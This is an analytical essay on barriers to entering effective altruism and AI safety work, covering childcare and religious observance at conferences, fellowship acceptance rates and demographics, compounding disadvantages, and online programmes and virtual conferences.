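Parents who have taken small children to EA conferences describe mixed experiences. One couple brought their 14-month-old daughter to an EAG. They took her into parts of two talks, and otherwise one parent missed the talks to look after her. About four months later, a stranger complained online about how much the baby had screamed. The parent disputed this and found the comment very unfriendly. Another mother took her baby out of talks when she became noisy, and one attendee thought everyone was happy to have the child around. Seeing the mother and baby together made the attendee feel better about having a family one day.

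Many parents leave their children with a partner instead. Wise (2025), in *Some hardworking dads in EA*, recalls her husband looking after their children alone during an EA conference. She notes that in heterosexual couples, the woman usually does more of the parenting. If so, a lack of childcare probably keeps more women than men away.

In a forum discussion about whether EA culture overlooks parents, one person answered that five of the ten best-known people in the movement had children. They also recognised at least eight parents among 32 people listed on Wikipedia. So parenthood is compatible with a prominent role, but someone who already has a reputation loses much less by missing a conference than a newcomer does.

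Some conferences in other fields give parents more help with childcare. In 2026, EuroPython, a conference for programmers, offered free professional childcare for children aged 19 months and over, and let parents of younger babies bring their own carer. SIGecom's *Travel & Childcare Grant* (2026), for a research conference on economics and computation, offered money towards care that parents arranged themselves. Researchers quoted in *Daycare at conferences* argued in 2018 that support for childcare, at home or at the event, would remove a major barrier to attending.

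Childcare grants would suit EAG better than a crèche because they avoid having children at the venue, which may cause insurance problems. If 2% of 1,500 attendees each received $500, the grants would cost $15,000, or $10 per attendee, compared with a net cost of about $850 per attendee at EAG London 2025. The 2% is a guess, but CEA could measure demand by adding a question to the application form.

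### Religious observance

A conference from Friday to Sunday overlaps with the main weekly worship of Muslims, Jews and Christians. According to MIT's *ORSEL Guide for Event Planners 2026-27* (2026), many Muslims attend prayers between noon and 2pm on Friday, and many Christians make Sunday services a priority. The guide also says that from sundown on Friday until an hour after sundown on Saturday, some Jews don't work, write or use electronic devices, including phones, card readers and automatic doors.

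Friday prayers are the easiest to fit in. In San Francisco in 2022, CEA opened the venue at 3.30pm on Friday, so a Muslim attendee could have prayed at a mosque first. An observant Jew would have had more trouble, because attendees needed the event app to collect their badge and arrange meetings. They could have registered before sunset on Friday and carried a printed schedule on Saturday, but couldn't have updated it when someone cancelled.

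Annual holidays can clash too. EAG London 2025 opened on 6 June, which was also Eid al-Adha, one of the two main Muslim festivals.

Neither the 2022 guide nor CEA's current FAQ mentions a prayer room, although the 2022 venue had a quiet working room and a nap room. CEA's catering is typically vegan, which avoids some religious dietary problems but doesn't make the food kosher. People who bring their own meals can usually store them in a fridge. In 2025, NeurIPS provided a prayer room, as well as halal and kosher meals for people who ordered them in advance. Adding a prayer room to an EAG would cost little, since it mostly requires an unused room and a sign.

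Religious groups within the movement also hold their own events. EA for Jews pays for hosts to run Shabbat dinners about EA and Jewish tradition, open to people of any background. EACH (2024), a network of Christians in EA, told people coming to its weekend conference to expect as much value from meetings and prayer as from the programme. These events give religious newcomers a way to meet people, but they are much smaller than EAG and attract fewer employers.

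### Volunteering for a free ticket

People with more time than money can sometimes volunteer at conferences. EAGxCDMX gave every volunteer a free ticket. Volunteers at an EA Global conference do two and a half hours of training beforehand and generally work one shift of four to six hours each day. For a three-day conference, that totals 14.5 to 20.5 hours.

A five-hour volunteer shift takes as long as twelve 25-minute meetings, about as many as the average attendee at EAG London 2025 had all weekend. CEA recommends volunteering to first-timers who don't expect to be fully booked, and volunteers say they value getting to know each other and the organisers. Volunteering makes more sense as a way to meet people than as a way to save money, because volunteers must first be admitted as attendees, and students and jobseekers can request a free EAG ticket without volunteering.

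### Unpaid preparation for a first job

A conference takes a few days, whereas a career change can take months of study, writing, meetings and applications, most of them unpaid.

An early-career applicant who writes under the name Ávila reported 18 rejections in 2024, 12 of them from EA organisations. Most applications were for jobs and internships related to AI safety, and many failed in the first round. By June, Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. If the average application took three hours, 30 would take 90 hours, more than two full working weeks. The account is anonymous and covers one person, who explicitly doesn't blame the rejections on bad hiring.

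Ávila asks employers to keep the first round short and to pay for longer tests. If 450 of 500 applicants are rejected after the first round, those 450 people spend a total of 1,350 hours on a three-hour form, but 225 on a half-hour form. But reviewers with less to read may rely more on degrees and famous employers, which would hurt people from other fields. A short question about how the applicant would approach a real problem would reduce that risk.

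Ávila also wants programmes to make admissions decisions earlier. Many don't finish until May, when the academic year ends at many US colleges, so students have little time to find housing or another job.

Ávila suggests that organisations publish the backgrounds of successful candidates so that applicants can avoid spending time on programmes that are unrealistic for them. One commenter objected that many EA employers give no weight to a PhD but hire many people who have one, because people who enjoy independent research tend to do PhDs. Publishing the share of hires with PhDs could put off suitable applicants who don't have one. Another commenter replied that it would still be informative if, say, one in ten applicants with a PhD got the job, compared with one in a hundred without. But those odds don't help someone who already knows they can do the work, and an example of a successful work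 test would probably help them more.

A commenter who had submitted almost 30 applications after a master's degree reassured Ávila that the first job is the hardest to get, and that applying is less stressful for people who already have a job. Having a job does reduce the financial stress, but it also takes up most of the time someone could spend preparing.

### Full-time and part-time training

Fellowships differ in their hours, their pay and whether participants have to move. The table shows how these differences affect someone who has a 40-hour job and takes home $1,200 a week. The programmes are invented, and each lasts 12 weeks. The full-time ones pay $1,000 a week, and living away from home costs an extra $400 a week.

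| Format | Hours a week, including any job | Training hours in total | Lost pay | Extra housing | Stipend | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, away from home | 40 | 480 | $14,400 | $4,800 | $12,000 | −$7,200 |
| Full-time, from home | 40 | 480 | $14,400 | $0 | $12,000 | −$2,400 |
| Part-time, unpaid, beside the job | 50 | 120 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Part-time, paid, with one day a week off the job | 42 | 120 | $2,880 | $0 | $3,000 | +$120 |

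A student with a free summer loses far less pay and may live at home rent-free, so the full-time programme could leave them better off. The employee loses $7,200 and risks having no job to return to unless the employer grants leave.

The unpaid part-time programme adds two hours of work to every weekday. A parent might start at 9pm, after the children are asleep, and would need 48 weeks at this pace to match the hours of the full-time programme. In the example, a modest stipend of $3,000 pays for one day a week away from the job, which cuts the working week from 50 hours to 42.

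### A mid-career editor's account

The fullest account of these problems comes from an editor who moved into AI safety after fifteen years in Russian-language media and now lives in the US. The editor argues that most routes into the field suit someone young, academic, English-speaking and able to move or work unpaid. A mid-career newcomer may have a mortgage, dependants or immigration restrictions that prevent them from treating a career change like another degree.

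The editor mainly argues that the barriers are linked, so removing one often isn't enough. For example, a free online course gives a working parent information but no contacts. A conference offers contacts but requires leave, childcare and perhaps a visa. An unpaid project might impress an employer, but the parent has to do it at night. According to the editor, this extra work displaces rest, health and relationships, and it favors people who are able to do it over those who could contribute most. Someone who spends six months preparing without an income relies on savings, family or a partner.

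Because these barriers are linked, one well-chosen remedy can ease several of them. Funding can free up time, as the last row of the table shows, and a paid project also gives the newcomer a contact who has seen their work.

The editor thinks newcomers can do more about some barriers than others. Employers may discount a foreign degree or overlook seniority in another field, but a good portfolio can partly make up for this. Newcomers often can't fix a lack of money or contacts through their own effort, and the editor considers the lack of contacts the hardest problem.

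This distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified. Building a portfolio takes many unpaid hours, so the credential gap is also easier to close for people with savings. Good public work can attract contacts, though much more slowly than an introduction.

The editor offers all this as one person's experience, not a representative study, and invites corrections. Most of the claims about time and money are plausible without a survey, because they follow from having a job and a family. But one account isn't enough to estimate how many capable people the field loses this way.

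### Paid projects and clearer steps

The editor first proposes paid, part-time work with a defined result, such as a trial task, a translation or a small evaluation of an AI model. Organisations should also explain which work samples they value. Someone who wants to test AI models could publish a small benchmark and explain its limits clearly. An operations specialist could document how they improved a process, and a translator could adapt a safety text and explain which concepts don't carry over. The editor admits to a bias, having bet on building such samples.

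AI tools have made these samples weaker evidence, because a newcomer can now produce a small benchmark in an afternoon without understanding it well. Employers can deal with this by asking the applicant to defend a few of the choices in a short call.

The editor also wants clearer instructions than "learn, network, write, volunteer, apply", and suggests that newcomers survey the field, choose a provisional direction, identify the most important skill they lack and produce one good piece of work before looking for feedback, paid projects or jobs. A person with ten hours a week will still take longer than a student, but will waste less of that time by following this order.

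The editor argues that giving someone unproven a small paid task gets the funder work it can check and shows whether the person is any good, without committing to a long grant. The editor is responding to the objection that money is limited and funders should be careful about whom they spend it on.

Trial tasks are a good answer financially, since 24 of them at $500 each would cost as much as one of the $12,000 stipends in the table. But someone has to define each task and review the result, and experienced people's time may be scarcer than money. If defining and reviewing a task takes five hours, 24 tasks would take 120 hours, or three weeks of a specialist's time. Organisations could reduce this time by giving several newcomers the same task and choosing work they need done anyway.

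## Who ends up working in AI safety

Money, borders, admissions, language and time hold some newcomers back much more than others, so they probably affect who ends up in the field. This is hard to check because nobody seems to have published a census of people who work in AI safety. The best figures come from the EA Survey, which covers a different but overlapping group, and from the few fellowships that publish admissions data.

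### The effective altruism community

In the 2024 EA Survey, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were non-binary or described their gender another way. Three-quarters identified as White and 10.3% as Asian. The median age was 31. Of the 1,652 people who named a university they had attended, almost 30% named one in the world's top 25, and Oxford was the most common answer.

The community has become older and less white, but its gender balance has changed little in recent years. The median age was 25 in 2014, and it has risen partly because people now join later, at an average age of about 28 in recent years compared with about 25 in the early ones. The share of respondents who identified as White fell from 88.5% in 2017 to 75% in 2024. The share who were men fell from 75.9% in 2014 to 67.9% by 2018 and has stayed close to that since. About 40% fewer people answered the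 survey in 2024 than in 2022, so small recent changes are hard to trust.

These EA survey results don't describe the AI safety field, because many respondents focus on other causes and many AI safety researchers would never fill in an EA survey.

### Applicants and places at fellowships

The most detailed figures on AI safety itself come from MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers do research with an experienced mentor for about three months. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, so its admissions decisions have a fairly direct effect on who works in the field. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026.

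In 2026 MATS published a series of analyses of its own admissions. One of them, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, covers the summer 2026 programme, which had 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out roughly the weakest tenth. MATS then scored the rest on research, technical and other skills, and 804 people reached the final stage. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and put 189 on their ranked lists. 126 people, or 5.7% of applicants, got an offer.

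Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, says that programmes like it accept 1–5% of applicants. SPAR can take about three times as many people as MATS because its participants work remotely, part-time and without a stipend, which makes it easier to enter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a programme in Cape Town with only ten places.

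| Programme | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% (about 7% of those who completed every stage) |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% |
| Pivotal | Typically about 3% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 33% of those who applied to six to ten |
| Cooperative AI Foundation fellowship, Cape Town | About 1% |

MATS changed its process between 2025 and 2026, so the small rise may not mean that getting in became easier. A forum user guesses in *Should I apply to a 3 5 acceptance rate fellowship* that acceptance rates across the field have stayed roughly constant for two years because programmes added places as interest grew. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

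Applying also takes a lot of time. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, counted 22 hours on a single MATS application, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors.

When acceptance rates are this low, people can't learn much from their own rejections. Someone from Africa who was moving into AI safety policy wrote on the EA Forum about repeated rejections from fellowships and wondered whether location played a part. It may well have, but an average applicant to ten programmes that each accept 3% has about a 74% chance of being rejected by all ten, wherever they live.

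MATS accepts all nationalities and says that roughly half of its fellows are international. That group would include a Canadian as well as a Kenyan, so we can't tell from it how many fellows come from low- and middle-income countries. The figures on gender are more informative. The table below uses data from MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, and "passed" means that an applicant met the mentors' standard.

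| MATS programme | Women among applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Early 2026 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across all four programmes, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. Most of the gender imbalance therefore already exists when people apply. Despite the similar pass rates, the selection process could still be biased against women if the women who applied were better qualified on average. The table also leaves out people who didn't give their gender, who made up more than a third of applicants in summer 2026. MATS says its data on race are harder to interpret, because many groups are small and many answers are missing.

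### What people in Australia and New Zealand find hardest

Admissions records can't show what newcomers struggle with. In 2024 someone who runs an AI safety organisation in the region interviewed 35 people in Australia and New Zealand for about an hour each, sorted their difficulties into 15 barriers, and then ran a survey on them. The 37 respondents included 17 people who worked in AI safety and 20 who hoped to. They rated each barrier from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). These are some of the average scores:

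| Barrier | All | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paid jobs | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Confusion about how much training they need | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| Lack of strong local networks | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| Financial limits | 2.24 | 2.92 | 1.90 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.08 | 1.23 | 2.50 |

On this scale 3 means "moderately" and 2 means "somewhat", so even the top barriers were moderate for the average respondent. Money mattered clearly more to governance respondents than to technical respondents, but only 13 people were in governance. If two of them had answered 0 instead of 5, their average would have fallen by 0.77 points and most of the gap would have disappeared.

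The moderate score for financial limits probably understates the problem. The top item combines location with pay, so some people may have reported money problems there. Anyone who had given up on the field because they couldn't afford it was also unlikely to be among the 37 participants.

Respondents also rated how often trying to build a career in the field had made them feel bad (for example, "low confidence, self-doubt, fear of failure"), from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Of the 36 who answered, 30 said at least sometimes, including 18 who said often or always. On a similar question about feeling lonely or disconnected, 26 said at least sometimes. The organiser called these symptoms of mental ill-health, which is too strong. Most people who try to enter a competitive profession doubt themselves sometimes, and the survey had no comparison group, such as junior doctors or actors.

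The shortage of local jobs may have eased a little since then. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported in January that Australia was about to launch an AI Safety Institute.

### How small disadvantages multiply

A group can be scarce in a field even though no single obstacle stops most of its members. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 equally able people want to work in AI safety, and each person has to get through four steps: a course, a conference, a fellowship and a first job. At each step, 80% of the remaining people in Group A pass, compared with 60% in Group B.

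| | Course | Conference | Fellowship | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (80% at each step) | 800 | 640 | 512 | 410 |
| Group B (60% at each step) | 600 | 360 | 216 | 130 |
| Group B, with the course step raised to 80% | 800 | 480 | 288 | 173 |

About three times as many people from Group A end up in jobs as from Group B. If organisers completely fix one step for Group B, its number in jobs rises only from 130 to 173, which closes about 15% of the gap. It doesn't matter which step they fix, because each fix multiplies the final number by four-thirds. Fixing two steps gives 230 and fixing three gives 307, so each fix adds more people than the one before. Someone who fixed one step and then looked at who got jobs might wrongly conclude that the fix had failed.

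Removing some barriers helps no one until the others are removed too. Suppose 1,000 people want to attend a conference, but each lacks travel money, a visa and permission to take time off work. Travel grants alone would get none of them there, and neither would grants and visas together. All 1,000 could attend once they also had time off.

If each step loses some people independently, a funder should start with the step that is cheapest to fix. But if most newcomers face several barriers at once, as the mid-career editor argued, the funder should support fewer people and remove all of their barriers. In that case, a trial of travel grants alone would show no benefit, even though the grants were necessary. Most groups probably include some people who need only a flight and others who need much more.

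MATS data show how moderate gaps at successive selection stages can multiply into a large one. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 49% of people who had applied before reached the final stage on the main research track, compared with 31% of first-timers. Of those who reached it, mentors ranked 26% of returning applicants and 15% of first-timers. Together, these gaps make returning applicants almost three times as likely to be on a mentor's list. MATS attributes most of the difference to the earlier stages, although in these figures the final stage contributes slightly more.

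That gap isn't necessarily a barrier. Returning applicants may know how to write a better application, which has little to do with research ability. They may also have improved since their last attempt, or the weaker ones may not have reapplied.

The route is also less rigid than the invented example suggests. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships into successive stages, with SPAR a step below MATS. But of 647 people who had attended one of nine well-known fellowships, only 12.4% had done another fellowship first, according to a manual check of their profiles. Many people skip steps, and those who can are probably the ones who already have a strong degree or a relevant job.

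### Why the field looks as it does

Barriers are only one possible reason for the make-up of these communities. Organisers may have recruited mainly at elite universities, some groups may be less interested in the work, or people may join and then leave.

Rethink Priorities plausibly attributes the large number of respondents from highly ranked universities at least partly to greater outreach there, and also to many of those universities being in English-speaking countries. Organisers could test the outreach explanation fairly easily by listing 40 universities with strong computer science departments, advertising a course at 20 of them chosen at random, and comparing how many good applicants came from each half. If the less famous universities among those 20 produced many good applicants, their students' earlier absence had little to do with a lack of ability or interest.

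Differences in interest are harder to measure. Machine learning is mostly male, so it would be unfair to judge MATS's gender balance against the whole population. A better test would be to describe AI safety jobs to a random sample of machine learning students who knew little about AI safety, and ask which they would consider. Even then, interest partly depends on barriers, since a student in Lagos who has never heard of a Nigerian AI safety researcher may not think of AI safety as a possible career.

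Women's share of MATS applicants rose from 24% to 31% in about a year and a half, which is some evidence against a fixed difference in interest between men and women. The number of women with machine learning skills can't have grown nearly that fast relative to men. Better outreach or the field's growing public profile seems more likely to explain the rise, though part of it could also come from a change in who chose to give their gender.

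A group could be underrepresented because few of its members join or because many leave. In the EA Survey, the share of women is higher among people who joined recently than among those who joined long ago. Either the movement has become better at recruiting women or women leave sooner than men, as they did in EA London's attendance records. The survey does little to show which, because about three-quarters of left-leaning respondents from 2022 couldn't be matched to a 2024 response, and the share was similar or higher in most other political groups. Nobody knows how many of them had left EA and how many just didn't fill in the form. To find out, organisers would need to keep contacting everyone who took an introductory course in a given year, including those who stopped coming.

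To measure the barriers, organisers could offer travel money, visa help and childcare to a random half of admitted newcomers, then count how many in each half attended and how many were working in the field two years later. It would also help if programmes published how many people from each group applied, got in, turned up and later found work. MATS has published more of these figures than anyone else, and they make it less likely that mentors are choosing men over equally qualified women on a large scale.

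### Whether a narrow intake narrows the questions

A lack of variety among researchers would be more than a question of fairness if it led the field to overlook important problems. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) of the ILINA Program, an African research organisation, argue that this has happened in research on how governments can prevent an AI catastrophe. They say most of this research looks only at the US, China and Europe, and assumes that countries in the global South can have little influence.

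They give several reasons to doubt that assumption. Companies could train powerful models in data centres in countries such as India, Singapore or Brazil. Workers in the global South already rate AI models' answers, and developers use these ratings in training. Local programmers can modify any openly released powerful model, possibly in dangerous ways. These countries have also helped shape international rules before, for example on climate change and patents for medicines. A safety regime designed around three jurisdictions could overlook both these activities and these countries' influence.

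Hiring can reinforce the narrow focus. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 recruitment round in which Open Philanthropy preferred governance candidates who specialised in the US, EU, UK or China. They accept that this focus is understandable, given where the leading companies are. If Washington and Nairobi had the same number of researchers, one more might well do more good in Washington. But Washington already has a great many, so the first careful study of AI data centres in India could easily be more useful than another paper on US export controls.

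Speakers in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) gave more examples. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia that employ hundreds of thousands of people, and argued that tests of how useful AI is to cybercriminals should draw on people who know how these criminals operate. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies said that Creole and Indigenous languages were missing from training data and that Caribbean countries depended on foreign AI systems. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program said that African safety researchers can study only the parts of a model that foreign companies choose to release.

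Kraprayoon's example is the most persuasive, because people in AI safety already worry about AI-assisted cybercrime and would want to know if their tests were unrealistic. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania, made the more radical criticism that the field chases undefined futures while data centres use up water and power that people in the Pacific need now. That is mainly a disagreement about what AI safety is for, and recruiting more people from the Pacific wouldn't settle it, though it would make it harder to ignore.

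MATS asked applicants to rank several AI risks and scored how closely their order matched a reference list. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the highest-scoring fifth but only 3.8% in the lowest. MATS recommends keeping the question as a low-effort and effective screen. But "effective" here means that it predicts whom mentors choose, which it would do even if mentors simply preferred people who agree with them. On the other hand, a low score may often reflect ignorance of the field rather than an original view of it, and many low scorers had weaker applications in other ways.

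A more varied intake may not be enough to change the research questions, because mentors largely decide what fellows work on. One person who came to MATS without a PhD, coding skills or experience in AI found that most mentors wanted to test very specific hypotheses, and felt unsure about applying at all. The Cape Town fellowship brought together people from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India and Brazil, but many of its mentors came from places like Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. If a fellowship wants new questions from new people, it could ask applicants to propose a project before they see the mentors' topics, and reserve a few places for the best proposals.

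### Giving places to the strongest candidates

A common-sense reply is that places are scarce and should go to the strongest candidates, wherever they come from. A mentor who chooses a weaker researcher in Nairobi over an excellent one in Boston will probably get less safety research done, and people in Nairobi have as much to lose from a dangerous AI system as anyone else.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so employers look for recruits who need very little supervision, and they can't tolerate many mistakes.

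Finding the strongest candidates is difficult. According to the same interviews, employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, ahead of credentials, job interviews and even publications. That makes sense for each employer, but an excellent researcher whom nobody in the field knows can be hard to tell from a mediocre one.

The same pattern appears in admissions. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants had such a referee. Part of the difference must come from real experience, since people usually get these references by doing relevant research. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, mic (2024) describes getting five offers after rejections in earlier rounds, and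 concludes that the main problem in those rounds was a lack of exciting AI safety research, not too few applications.

Written applications are also a weak guide to performance. MATS (2026) found that the information in them explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the programme. A coding test strongly predicted who got in but barely predicted how well they then did. Mentors only rated people who were admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on the test, so the test may still help screen out weak applicants.

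People in the field also disagree about what "strongest" means, so they would choose different candidates. In one public exchange, someone who hires for another organisation said that the typical MATS participant had become worse over the years, and that half of participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A MATS representative disputed this and said that mentors now care more about whether fellows can run experiments well.

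MATS had about 17 applicants for every offer in summer 2026. Because it had imperfect information about them, it probably turned down quite a few who would have done as well as those it accepted. Among similarly strong candidates, a mentor loses little by choosing one who knows how Indian regulators work or speaks a language that safety tests don't cover.

Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship does. A trial would let newcomers earn the kind of reference that insiders already have. Organisations would have to pay participants properly, though, because few people with a job and a family can take four weeks off without pay.

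## Online courses, virtual conferences and remote programmes

Online programmes suit people who can't leave a job for a four-week work trial but can spare two evenings a week. Nobody has to fly, get a visa or resign, and most programmes are free. They can teach newcomers the ideas, but most do much less to connect them with someone who can vouch for their work. Remote mentored research is the main exception.

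| Format | What a participant does | Price | Selection | Barriers it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and recorded talks | Studies alone at any hour | Free | None | Money, distance, admissions, fixed hours |
| Facilitated course | Reads and joins a weekly discussion | Usually free | Short application, limited places | Money, distance |
| Online group | Chats, joins calls, works alongside others | Usually free | Little or none | Lack of a local group |
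| Virtual conference | Watches talks and has video meetings over a weekend | Free | Open or nearly open | Travel, visas, most of the admissions bar |
| Mentored research | Works part-time on a project for a few months | Free, usually unpaid | Competitive | Moving to a hub, leaving a job |

### Free reading and recorded talks

A newcomer can read the EA Forum, subscribe to a newsletter or watch past conference talks without anyone's permission. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that the number of visitors who viewed at least three pages of its website rose by 30% in 2025, while the number of people who logged in to the forum barely changed. Its newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers in early 2026, but only 14,535 people clicked a link in it during 2025.

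CEA also runs an online board of jobs, courses and other opportunities. The number of visitors who clicked on three or more listings rose from 504 to 1,273, even though CEA held back on marketing because it didn't think the board was ready. The board helps people who live far from a hub hear about advertised openings, but not unadvertised ones.

Recorded talks seem to matter less than meeting people. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) decided to record fewer sessions, largely because few people watched the ones it had uploaded. An analysis for the Centre of conference feedback from 2016 to 2020 found that attendees' willingness to recommend an event was more closely linked to feeling welcome and meeting people than to enjoying the talks. This is only a correlation, and only among people who attended, but it suggests that newcomers who can't travel mostly miss out on meeting other attendees.

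### Facilitated courses

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Courses on effective altruism* lists an introductory and an in-depth programme, both of which ran from 6 July to 30 August 2026. *Intro to Effective Altruism* describes the introductory programme as taking 28 hours over eight weeks. Each week participants spend about two hours on readings, podcasts or videos, then discuss them for 90 minutes in a small group with a facilitator. They must be over 18, speak English and have internet access, but need no prior knowledge.

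Course discussions can help newcomers find out within a week that they have misunderstood an argument, which reading alone doesn't do, and a regular schedule makes it harder to drop out. But that schedule is a problem for people who work irregular shifts. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *In-Depth EA Program*, for example, requires participants to attend seven of the eight sessions.

The courses are free, but places are limited. In an older version of its *EA Virtual Program Application*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it had to select participants because it had a limited number of facilitators. The 769 people who finished one of its online courses in 2025 would fill about 128 groups of six. If each group met for a total of 12 hours over eight weeks, facilitators would spend more than 1,500 hours on calls, not counting preparation.

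In 2025 CEA also launched a four-day online bootcamp for people who want to move into a high-impact career. It had considered building on the eight-week format, but chose the shorter one after researching what participants needed. The bootcamp suits people who find it easier to take a few days off than to keep evenings free for eight weeks. CEA says the bootcamp shows signs of promise but gives no separate figures for it.

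The number of people who finished CEA's online courses rose by 37% in 2025, from 561 the year before. CEA's growth report doesn't give the number who started, so it doesn't show how many dropped out. It also doesn't show what the graduates did next. Rory Fenton, who joined CEA in January 2026 to lead its evaluation work, told a forum user that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority.

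BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, runs online courses on AI safety and biosecurity, so newcomers who care mainly about these risks don't have to take a general EA course first. Courses and conferences can also lead to each other. *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team* describes someone who joined a career planning programme because of a 2024 conference in Latin America, took BlueDot's introductory biosecurity course, then began helping with a biosecurity introduction at a local group. This is one selected story, so it doesn't show how common the route is.

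### Online groups and shared offices

EA Anywhere is an online group for people who have no local group or can't get to one. Some people in the movement also use virtual offices, where they work at the same time on video or in a simulated room and chat during breaks.

One regular user of an online office argued on the EA Forum that CEA should direct conference attendees to one, because people who meet at a conference have to schedule every conversation after they fly home, and most stop doing so even if they liked each other. The user had met many more promising people through single conversations than through the online office, but had met almost all the people who became important to them through the office.

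A CEA organiser replied that the user was generalising too much from personal experience. The organiser wrote that many people find virtual contact draining and that retreats seem better at producing close friendships. Neither had data on how often an online office leads to a lasting relationship.

Online offices could help newcomers even if they don't make close friends there. Someone in a city with no AI safety researchers could see the same few people online every week and ask them small questions that don't justify a scheduled call. But this works only if experienced people also attend, and they may have less reason to if they already have colleagues to talk to.

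### Virtual conferences and EA Connect

EAGxVirtual, the online version of CEA's regional conferences, had 900 participants from 75 countries in 2022, according to EA Anywhere (2023). Berezhnoi (2023) reported in *Progress Open Thread* that more than 1,300 people joined the next edition, which EA Anywhere hosted. Admission didn't depend on prior involvement in EA, and the organisers wrote in *Curious about EAGxVirtual?* (2023) that they were accepting the vast majority of applicants.

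After CEA took over the conference and renamed it EA Connect, attendance at its virtual events more than doubled, from 1,230 in 2024 to 2,630 in 2025. The 2025 figure was well above attendance at EAG London. Zach and Oscar call EA Connect 2025 the largest event CEA has run.

Registration for EA Connect was free, open to everyone and took about a minute. Two weeks before the event, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) had more than 3,000 registrations and expected over 1,500 newcomers. It put people who had never been accepted to an EAG or EAGx on a "Foundation Path", and those accepted in recent years on a "Collaboration Path". Everyone could attend the talks, career fair and meetups, and could message anyone. But people on the Foundation Path could request one-on-one meetings only with mentors, while those on the Collaboration Path could request them with each other and with newcomers.

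The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had recruited about 120 mentors and warned that some newcomers might not get a meeting. One 15-minute meeting for each of the 1,500 newcomers would take each mentor only a little over three hours across the three days. But CEA told mentors they didn't have to accept requests (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025), and some newcomers probably asked for several meetings.

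The restriction protects experienced attendees from hundreds of requests, which makes them more likely to come. CEA also says that newcomers at past conferences gained more from structured mentoring than from unguided networking. But many people attend online because they have never been able to reach a conference in person, and they get the more limited version. People accepted to EA Global who couldn't get a visa still qualified for the Collaboration Path, so the organisers of EA Connect advised people to apply to EA Global 2026. A newcomer who meets the EA Global bar could therefore gain from applying even if they can't travel.

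The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was considering separate events for newcomers and experienced attendees in 2026. In late October 2026, it listed nine upcoming conferences through May 2027, all in person, but it may not have announced a virtual one yet. Eevee (2025), in *More virtual/hybrid EAG(x) participation options?*, asked for a virtual conference every three to four months after costs and personal problems prevented a trip to EAG Bay Area.

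### Who gets in when a conference moves online

A count of 75 countries could include many with only one attendee each, so the share of attendees from each region would be more informative. One person who had been to EAGxBerlin, EAG New York and EA Connect noticed considerably more people from the global South at EA Connect, as one would expect, though this is only an impression.

Scientific meetings provide better evidence. When several of them moved online in 2020, women's attendance rose by as much as 253% over earlier in-person meetings, and attendance by students and postdoctoral researchers rose by as much as 344%. More scientists also attended from countries outside the ten that produce the most research. At three meetings designed to be online from the start, scientists from these countries made up 31–38% of attendees.

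The percentages for women and students are the largest increases found at any of these meetings. Total attendance also rose, so these groups' shares grew by less. The pandemic left researchers with few other meetings to attend, but cheaper and easier access probably explains some of the change.

### Do virtual attendees make useful contacts?

The main objection to virtual conferences is that they provide the talks but not the introductions that lead to work. EAG London in 2021 allows the most direct comparison, because about 900 people attended in person and 630 online. The table compares it with CEA's in-person conferences in 2024, using costs per connection calculated from CEA's averages.

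| Event | New connections per attendee | Recommendation score (out of 10) | Net cost per attendee | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAG London 2021, online | 2.4 | 8.1 | No figure | No figure |
| EAG London 2021, in person | 10.2 | 9.1 | No figure | No figure |
| EAG conferences, 2024 | 9.4 | 8.8 | $1,300 | $138 |
| EAGx conferences, 2024 | About 9 | 8.9 | $580 | $64 |

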